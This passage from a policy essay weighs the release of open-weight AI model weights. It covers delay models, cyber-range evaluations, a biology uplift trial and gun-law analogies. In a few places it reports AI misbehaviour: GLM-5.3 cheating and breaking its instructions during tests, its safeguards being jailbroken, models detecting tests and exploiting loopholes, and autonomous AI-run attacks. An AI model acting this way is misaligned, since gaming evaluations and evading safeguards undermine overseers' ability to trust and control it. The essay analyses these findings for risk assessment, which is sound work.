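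This is a good rule for an industry agreement or a law, which can change what many laboratories do at once. But an American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing, so lawmakers should still take into account the releases their law wouldn't prevent.

### Sophisticated and opportunistic attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers. A state agency or large criminal group may be able to get a substitute whatever the developer decides, since it can often steal weights, buy access through a middleman or train its own model. An opportunistic attacker, such as a teenager who tries to break into a school's computers because a free tool makes it easy, will probably give up if the tool isn't available.

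Many attackers are somewhere between the two. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A trained biologist working alone might have plenty of knowledge but almost no money. Zhang finds that developers often don't state their assumptions about attackers, which makes their safety tests hard to interpret. A test showing that a model doesn't help a beginner is weak evidence of whether it would help the biologist.

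### A model of delay

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns these ideas into a mathematical model. It has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers, and the many separate organisations and programmers who defend software, whom he calls distributed defenders. A developer already has a model that could help all of them, and it can choose among four policies:

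- controlled access through its own servers or another gate
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does
- immediate release of the weights with default safeguards
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions

Commey compares the policies by their welfare, or total benefits minus total harms over time, with later years counting for less. At his discount rate of 0.35, a harm one year from now counts about 30% less than the same harm today.

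If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. Each group has an acquisition rate, λ, which is the sum of the rates for all its routes to a substitute. For example, if theft has a rate of 0.2 a year, copying through distillation 0.25 and a rival's release 0.5, λ is 0.95. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next week stays the same however long it has searched, so the average wait is 1/λ years.

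His illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Nobody has measured the real rates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, but that estimate covers only the time until a similar model appears, and a small hospital may take much longer than a spy agency to get it working.

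Even with controlled access, each group will eventually find a substitute. With ρ as the discount rate, the share of the total discounted time for which a group has the capability is:

λ / (λ + ρ)

This share comes to 73% for sophisticated adversaries and 67% for defenders. Immediate release would give both groups 100%, so controlled access delays both, and adversaries lose 27% of their time with the capability while defenders lose 33%. The share rises with λ, so restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

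### What release adds after one year

A policymaker may instead want to know how much more capability each group will have on a particular date. Let q be the usefulness of the model to a group. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. On average, release therefore adds:

q × e^(−λt)

If the model is equally useful to everyone and q is 1, the figures after one year are:

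| Group | Acquisition rate per year | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | About 0% | About 1 |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries here because a larger share of defenders would otherwise still be waiting. This can change if the model is more useful for attack. Commey sets usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds more to the adversaries for roughly the first seven months, but after a year the gains are about 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders.

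The order also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. This could happen if most defenders were large technology companies and most serious attackers were small gangs. The case for release based on delay therefore depends on which group finds substitutes faster, and it could be either one.

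The calculation also assumes that everyone can use released weights immediately. That is unrealistic for a model as large as Kimi K3, which Moonshot recommends running on at least 64 specialised processors. In a version of the calculation that includes delays after release, Commey finds that immediate release with safeguards beats a defender-first window only if defenders get the released model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

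### How opportunistic attackers change the answer

Opportunistic attackers gain the most capability from release because they have almost no substitutes. Whether this matters depends on how much harm they can do with it. Suppose one unit of capability prevents one unit of harm when defenders have it and causes one unit when sophisticated adversaries have it. Before counting opportunistic attackers, release prevents 0.50 units of harm after a year and causes 0.39, for a net benefit of 0.11. Opportunistic attackers as a group gain a full unit of capability. If they do even an eighth as much harm with it as sophisticated adversaries would, they cause about 0.13 units, and release does more harm than good.

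These invented numbers leave out other benefits of release, such as privacy and competition, and the drawback that released weights can't be recalled. But they show why it isn't enough to argue that spies and organised criminals will get the model anyway, since that argument covers only the people whom restriction affects least.

If a government withholds a model because of a hostile state that already has an equivalent, it does not reduce that state's capability and may leave defenders with worse tools. Only the other harms that withholding prevents can then justify it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that policies focused solely on restriction may make AI use less visible without reducing the risk proportionally.

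Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards on open weights but that many opportunistic ones won't. In his baseline, safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders, so a removable safeguard can still be worthwhile. The 62% may be too high, however, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues describe something similar with fine-tuned image models.

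### When a defender-first window works

Early access to a model gives selected defenders a head start only if they put protections in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have installed the fix.

Commey calls the rate at which selected defenders finish this work μ. If the window lasts τ years and λ is the sophisticated adversaries' rate, the chance that the defenders finish in time is:

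μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries find a substitute if the window never ended. The second part lowers that chance to account for the window ending. In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so protection takes about five months on average. Defenders then succeed about 42% of the time with a three-month window and about 70% with a one-year window. An unlimited window raises this only to 72%, because adversaries can still find a substitute first.

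If the defenders are slow and the adversaries are fast, a long window can be almost useless. With μ at 0.5 and λ at 4, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time. The formula also describes one representative group of defenders, so it doesn't cover organisations that the developer didn't select.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about windows. They model a race in which an attacker has to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides a better AI model also speeds up the attacker, who has fewer steps to complete. In their model, when both sides move from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and defenders end up hardly better off. Garfinkel and Dafoe's software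 model was more hopeful partly because it left out the delay between finding a flaw and protecting users.

A defender who gets a new model before the attacker does can start protecting users before the attacker is ready. Landolt and colleagues tested four successive model upgrades, using many plausible values for each side's abilities. Releasing to the defender first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials for each upgrade. For Mythos Preview, their main estimate of the best period of defender-only access was 24 weeks.

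Landolt and colleagues, however, assume that the attacker stays one generation behind until the window closes and can't steal the new model or find a substitute. If we put a 24-week window into Commey's formula with his baseline rates, the window succeeds only about 58% of the time. Landolt and colleagues also got their estimates of each side's abilities from five simulated experts, all run on the same language model. Their result is good evidence that a head start is valuable if defenders have one, but not that a developer can provide one.

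### When broad release beats control

Restricting a model prevents less harm when sophisticated adversaries can find substitutes faster. In a simplified version of his model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey calculates how fast they must find substitutes for broad release to be better than restriction.

At the baseline rate of 0.95, sophisticated adversaries under control would still do 73% of the harm they would do if they had the model from the first day, so control prevents only 27% of that harm. Release is therefore better if the extra defence and everyday benefits outweigh the combined total of that 27%, opportunistic misuse, and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights.

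More generally, let θ be the share of the adversaries' harm that these other effects fail to make up for. Broad release beats control when the adversaries' rate is above:

λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

If the other effects offset 40% of the harm, θ is 0.6 and the threshold is about 0.53 a year, or an average wait of just under two years. If they offset only 20%, the threshold rises to 1.4 a year, an average wait of about nine months.

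Sometimes there is no threshold, because how fast adversaries find substitutes doesn't change which choice is better. If opportunistic misuse and irreversibility outweigh the benefits of release, control is always better. If the benefits outweigh all the harm adversaries would do with the model, release is better even if they would never have found a substitute.

### What the simulations show

In Commey's full model, harm can grow faster than the capability gap between attackers and defenders. At his baseline values, the best policy is a defender-first window, even though adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this figure as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

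He then varied 13 inputs together, including the acquisition rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of release. He calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations, then repeated this with narrower and wider input ranges.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
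| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The 43.6% is the share of combinations in which safeguarded release won, not the chance that it is the right policy. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate competing effects and did not estimate them from data. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of combinations with the narrow ranges but 32.3% with the wide ones, where it almost ties with safeguarded release.

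Controlled access's share of wins falls from 25.3% when adversaries' speed in finding substitutes is in the slowest quarter of its main range to 12.9% when it is in the fastest. The share rises from 2.5% when opportunistic misuse is in its lowest quarter to 38.2% when it is in its highest. In these simulations, the case for control depends more on the number of casual attackers and the damage they do than on the speed of spies and organised criminals.

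The paper is a preprint by a single author, and it doesn't prove that release is preferable. Commey says a real decision would require estimates of inputs that nobody has measured, such as how long defenders take to get substitutes and how much harm newly enabled attackers would do. The model also takes the harm from a rare catastrophe as an input, so it can't be used to determine how much weight to give a possible engineered pandemic. He varies the size of the everyday benefits of release, but never tests a case in which release brings fewer everyday benefits than control.

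## What has been measured in cyber security and biology

The numbers in Commey's model are illustrative, but testers have measured a few of the quantities they represent. The best evidence is on how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. There is much less evidence on what attackers and defenders gain in practice. In biology, the evidence is mainly one randomised laboratory trial and developers' tests of their own models.

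### How long a capability stays closed

Testers measure an open-weight model's lag by finding a closed model that performs equally well and counting the months between the two releases. If an open-weight model released in June matches a closed one released in February, the lag is four months. During those months, withholding the closed model's weights can keep the capability from people who can neither steal a copy nor get an account.

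In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of this lag for cyber security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts per task. Eighteen tasks called for a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need someone with at least ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as the older Opus 4.5.

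AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even then. DeepSeek's lag on this range is therefore more than seven months, although AISI summarises its findings as a lag of four to seven months. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them.

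Other testers have made similar comparisons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models across several fields. In July, CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to match that of Opus 4.6, as AISI had done. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for cyber security alone.

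| Tester | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Several fields combined | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
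| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber security | 6 to 7 |

The measured lag varies by several months depending on the test, even for the same model. The lag seems to be shrinking, since open models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind in AISI's internal tests. Every lag in the table is also shorter than the wait of just over a year that Commey assumed for sophisticated adversaries.

Kimi K3, the model that set off the public dispute in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. They also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored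 24%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

However, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April. The lag behind closed models is only about three months if one success is enough, and longer if an attacker needs a model that usually works. The two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten.

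How reliable an attack must be depends on the consequences of failing. If Kimi K3 really had a 10% chance of success per run, someone who could try 22 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are easy in a simulation where nobody responds to alarms, but in a guarded network the first failure might alert the defenders. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anything from below 1% to about 45%.

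A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. AISI tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the best closed models can handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

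### GLM-5.3 and the end of Mythos Preview's head start

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and held back the weights for two weeks, then released them under the permissive MIT licence. With Commey's baseline rates, a two-week head start for defenders would succeed only about 9% of the time.

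*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, says that attackers now have access to models similar to Mythos Preview. If this is right, the organisations that Anthropic had allowed to use Mythos Preview since April had a head start of at most about 21 weeks, slightly less than the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues estimated would be best.

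Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 is weaker than that. The best closed models six or seven months before its release were those of January and February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The results may differ because Fasano and colleagues concentrate on building complete attacks, while Barry's index combines several tests. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and had warned that this would happen, so independent tests deserve more weight here.

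Test scores can also mislead when a model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks but, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions. A model that gets an answer by breaking the rules may lack the skill the test was supposed to measure, though a criminal using it in a real attack wouldn't mind the rule-breaking.

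Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), used a lag of four to six months to predict that open-weight models would match the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). To meet that date, open developers would have to repeat the frontier's recent jumps as quickly as they repeated earlier progress. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether they would.

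### What attackers gain

Haigh made his forecast after AISI reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest range. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with help from the American security company SpecterOps. It is better defended than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant a route for an attacker to find. The models started with no passwords and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

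Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 60% less. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

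Several features of the test made the models' job easier. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. One of Windows' defences for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The computers also lacked any software fixes issued since September. A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, so they didn't have to break in from outside first.

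Other features of the test probably made the results too low. AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could improve them. Haigh also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He considers it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he doesn't take the test as evidence that they could get past a capable security team.

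AISI didn't measure uplift, which is how much more a human attacker could do with the model than without it. A skilled criminal group could already break into many networks, so it might mostly gain speed and lower costs. Someone who can't program could gain much more from a model that does nearly everything by itself.

Open-weight models can make repeated attempts very cheap. In AISI's July tests, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures overstate DeepSeek's cost advantage, because its cheap runs didn't get as far. But AISI also found that on tasks both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

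*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviews reports of misuse from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In these reports, criminals and state groups mainly used language models to do familiar work faster, such as gathering information about targets, writing malicious software and composing messages to trick people. They rarely used the models for new kinds of attack.

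That may be changing. Happe and colleagues say that the JadePuffer case, in July 2026, was the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely on its own. In another case, attackers used an open-source harness to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously. A harness is software that lets a model operate other programs, and an open-source one can run a closed model, so we can't tell from this whether the attackers relied on open weights.

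By December, the reported victims of AI-assisted attacks included the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services down for days. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a better-written email to a fully automated break-in. To estimate uplift, investigators would have to work out which attacks would have failed without AI.

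Developers' reports also don't cover the use of downloaded weights, so misuse of open-weight models could be common and hardly appear in the reports. Such misuse was probably less common until recently, because autonomous hacking required frontier models that were available only through hosted access. But Happe and colleagues cite newer research in which small models achieve competitive results.

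Built-in safeguards did little to stop attacks in tests of the open models. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. Even much stronger safeguards on GLM-5.3 would do little to stop determined attackers, because anyone who has the weights can remove them.

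### What defenders gain

The largest reported gain for defenders comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The figure comes from Anthropic, which chose to restrict the release, and it counts flaws found rather than fixes installed. An attacker may need only one unfixed flaw, and 500 would remain if defenders had fixed 95% of 10,000.

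The number also doesn't measure how many attacks the programme prevented. Some of those flaws might have stayed hidden for years, while attackers with GLM-5.3 might have found others within weeks. Repairing a flaw is much more valuable if attackers would soon have found it. To estimate the benefit, researchers could give an open-weight model the unrepaired versions of the same programs and see which of the flaws it finds.

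The NCSC now tells organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days. It also advises them to take offline any internet-facing systems they can't scan, repair or monitor. This is demanding for a hospital with two IT staff, who may want to check that a repair won't crash the patient records system before installing it. The advice is a sign of how fast the NCSC thinks attackers could move, but it isn't evidence that defenders can keep up.

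Some of the NCSC's other advice doesn't depend on speed. Passkeys, tested backups and fewer internet-connected systems would help against human attackers too, and Haigh says none of the advice is new. A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should concentrate more on this kind of security and less on guardrails and export bans, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". The lag estimates support part of this argument, since restriction seems to delay access by months rather than years. But a few months could still help if defenders use them to repair the most important software.

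In the best-known case of defenders relying on open weights, Hugging Face used an open model to respond to the July attack after closed models had blocked its investigation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* identifies the model as GLM-5.2, and The Decoder also reports that the company used open-weight models. Press accounts of a single incident can't show how much time the open model saved or how often defenders run into the same problem. A closed-model developer could also have avoided the problem by approving security teams in advance for access with fewer refusals.

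Another benefit AISI mentions is that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, without sending any data to the model's developer. This could be important after a break-in, when investigators may have to search through customer records and stolen passwords that they may not be allowed to send to another company.

Low prices can also help defenders. At AISI's estimate of $46 a run, a small firm could afford to have GLM-5.2 attack a copy of its own network every week. The firm would still need someone to understand the results and fix the weaknesses, and AISI's tests didn't measure whether small firms could do that.

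### Biology: the trial by Hong and colleagues

Most biological evaluations compare a model's answers to written questions with those of experts. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a trial that instead measured what people could do in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either language models from mid-2025 or only the internet.

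In the group with language models, 5.2% of participants (roughly four of about 76) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (roughly five of about 76) in the group without them. The trial found no sign that the models helped novices complete the whole sequence.

But so few people finished that the trial could rule out only a very large effect and could easily have missed a fairly large one. Suppose ten people had finished in the language-model group and five in the other. That would look like a doubling, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in roughly one trial in five.

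Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit, or a reduction of about a quarter in the chance of success.

Modest benefits at each step could compound over a long procedure. If someone had to succeed at three independent steps, and a model made success at each 1.4 times as likely, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The completion rates in the trial show no such effect, but they are too uncertain to rule it out.

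The result doesn't show that mid-2025 models were safe to release without restrictions. The people who worry biosecurity experts most are rare, and a model that made no difference to 152 novices but gave one unusually skilled person the missing information would look harmless in a trial of this size. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack and might need help with only one difficult step.

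The trial doesn't settle how much later models would help novices. A newer model might notice a mistake in a photograph of an experiment or give clearer advice when something goes wrong, and novices might then do much better. But better scores on written tests don't guarantee this, since knowing the right answer is different from carrying out the work by hand. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models, preferably with more people and several levels of experience.

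### Developers' biological assessments

Anthropic sounded more worried in the same month. According to Zhang, the company acknowledged that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It also warned that ruling out the next level of danger might soon become difficult or impossible with current methods.

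This is consistent with the trial, because Hong and colleagues studied beginners, whereas Anthropic was considering governments with laboratories, money and trained staff. "Cannot rule out" also reflects the limits of the tests and doesn't prove that the model provides such help. A cautious developer could add safeguards even without that proof. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies did so in 2025, after their tests couldn't rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

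When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it couldn't rely on adding safeguards later. Before the release, it tried to make the model as capable as possible at biology, to see what a determined user might achieve. Zhang reports that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's best closed model at the time. Other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well.

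The best models in that test also came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. On other tasks, such as finding the fault in a laboratory procedure, they fell far short of experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but wouldn't significantly advance what the best models could already do. This is a marginal-risk argument, so the problem of the rising baseline applies to it.

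Testing may also become less reliable as models improve. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Canadian research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability even if they tested for it.

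### What experts expect

Zhang cites 2025 polling by Potter and colleagues that found growing agreement among experts that AI may favour attackers in cyber security, at least in the short term. He points out that defenders hesitate to use unreliable AI tools in the systems attackers are most likely to target. The experts were polled before defenders had used Mythos Preview, so they might answer differently now. Their expectations are also weaker evidence than a count of successful attacks.

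Happe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the costs of attack and defence. They expect AI to favour attackers in the short term, but say it may make good security available to more people in the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model also favours attackers at first and defenders later. Happe and colleagues contrast hacking, which almost anyone can afford to start doing with a language model, with biology, where the expense of setting up a laboratory limits misuse.

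### Quantities that remain unmeasured

The argument over release also depends on several quantities that these tests, trials and surveys didn't measure:

- the share of the flaws found under Project Glasswing that users have since patched, and how long this took
- how often the newest models succeed when a competent security team is trying to stop them
- how much a human attacker gains from a model, at different levels of skill
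- how much misuse of downloaded weights already takes place
- how many opportunistic attackers would use an open-weight model but give up if they had only hosted access
- how long small organisations take to make good use of a newly released model
- how much 2026 models help novices or trained biologists with real laboratory work
- how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology, since AISI warns that its cyber results don't apply to other abilities

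## What happened when real weapons and hacking tools spread

Guns, missiles, nuclear weapons and hacking tools have been spreading for decades, so researchers have studied the effects of their spread, which nobody can measure yet for AI. People on both sides of the AI dispute rely on beliefs about these weapons. Two of those beliefs, that armed citizens deter criminals and that terrorists with rocket launchers would cause carnage, don't fit the evidence very well.

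### Guns carried in public

In 1980 most American states either refused permits to carry a hidden handgun or let officials decide who deserved one. Most states have since adopted right-to-carry laws. Many of these are "shall-issue" laws, under which officials must give a permit to anyone who meets fixed conditions, such as passing a background check. Because states changed their laws in different years, researchers could compare crime in states with and without the new laws.

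Lott and Mustard (1997), in *Crime, Deterrence, and Right-to-Carry Concealed Handguns*, studied laws that let people carry concealed handguns, using data from American counties for 1977 to 1992. They concluded that the laws reduced murders by nearly 8% and violent crime by about 5%, and that if the remaining states had adopted them in 1992, about 1,500 fewer people would have been murdered each year. They argued that the laws deter criminals and make even unarmed people safer, because a robber can't tell who has a hidden gun. They also found that criminals switched to property crimes in which they were unlikely to meet the victim, which is what we would expect if the laws deterred them.

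The economist David Friedman illustrated the idea with muggers who attack old ladies. If one lady in ten carries a gun and one in ten of those kills her attacker, one mugger dies per hundred muggings, and few purses hold enough money to justify that risk. Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017), in *Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime*, reply that a mugger can continue mugging by hitting the lady over the head first or carrying a gun himself.

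In 2005 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that the evidence was too fragile to support either side, because small changes to the statistical model changed the results. One of the panel's 16 members, James Q. Wilson, dissented because he thought the laws reduced murder.

The choice of years may explain some of this fragility. VerBruggen (2022), in *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?*, points out that the states slowest to adopt the laws were unusually urban. Murder rose much faster there than elsewhere before the early 1990s and then fell much faster, perhaps because of the crack epidemic and later improvements in policing. A study that stops in 1992 therefore compares states that had adopted the laws with these states at their worst, which would make the laws look protective. Continuing the study for another 20 years adds the steep fall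 in murders in these states, which could make the laws look harmful.

Donohue, Aneja and Weber tried to solve this problem with a method called synthetic control. For each of 33 states that adopted a right-to-carry law between 1981 and 2007, they built a weighted average of other states whose crime had followed nearly the same path before the law. They used this average to estimate what would have happened without the law. After ten years, violent crime in the states with the laws was 13% to 15% higher than these estimates. Murder was also higher, but not by enough to rule out chance.

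This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the method can't rule out that something else reduced crime in the comparison states after they were matched. VerBruggen also finds it odd that carrying more guns would increase violent crime in general without clearly increasing murder, since guns are supposed to make fights deadlier. Police record murders much more reliably than assaults. Moody and Marvell (2019), in *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?*, call the results "fragile and most likely incorrect". They object to the synthetic controls and to weighting states by population, which gives California far more influence than Wyoming. The three economists answered that crime researchers routinely use such weights.

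Reviewers at RAND, an American research organisation, have become more confident that shall-issue concealed-carry laws cause harm. *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (RAND, 2020) rated the evidence that these laws increase violent crime as limited, and the evidence on homicide as inconclusive. *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (RAND, 2023) reported "supportive" evidence, RAND's highest rating, that the laws increase firearm violence. The fifth and last scheduled edition of the review, published in January (RAND, 2026), covers 207 studies, compared with 67 in the first. It gives the top rating to the evidence that shall-issue laws increase total homicides, firearm homicides and violent crime, according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026).

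Researchers have also started to find out why crime might rise. Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Why do right to carry laws increase violence?*, studied 217 large cities over 41 years. After states adopted right-to-carry laws, gun thefts rose by 50%. People who carry guns often leave them in cars, where thieves look for them. The share of violent crimes that police solved also fell, by 9% to 18%. John Lott and Carl Moody had disputed both explanations the year before, according to *Crime Prevention Research Center* (2024), a page from the NRA, the main American gun-rights group.

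The newest laws go further and let people carry a hidden gun without any permit. Parker's July 2026 study, described in *Guns in Public*, covered eleven states that made this change between 2015 and 2019. Violent crime rose by about 7% within a year and assaults with guns by about 12%, while assaults with other weapons didn't change significantly. That contrast makes it less likely that crime was rising for an unrelated reason. However, she followed mostly rural states for only one year, and earlier studies of such laws found mixed effects or none.

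Most of the recent evidence is therefore against Lott and Mustard, though the size of the effect remains uncertain. This weakens the "good guy with a gun" argument as a model for AI. Criminals may respond to better-armed victims by arming themselves. Donohue, Aneja and Weber estimate that the share of robberies committed with a gun rose by 35% over ten years. Attackers with AI could respond to better-defended networks in the same way. Lawful holders can also lose control of what they have. Stealing a company's login for a restricted AI model is roughly like stealing a pistol from a parked car, though nobody needs to steal access to a model whose weights are openly available.

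AI deters attackers less than guns do. A mugger whose victim has a gun may die, but someone who attacks a hospital's network from another country usually loses only some time if the hospital's AI blocks the attack.

The gun studies also measure the effects of a fairly small change. Americans already owned about 300 million guns, and the laws mainly affected how many people carried them in public. A 15% rise in violent crime is serious but far from a collapse of public order, and we can't infer from it what would happen if a whole population received a new and much more powerful capability at once.

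### Shoulder-fired missiles

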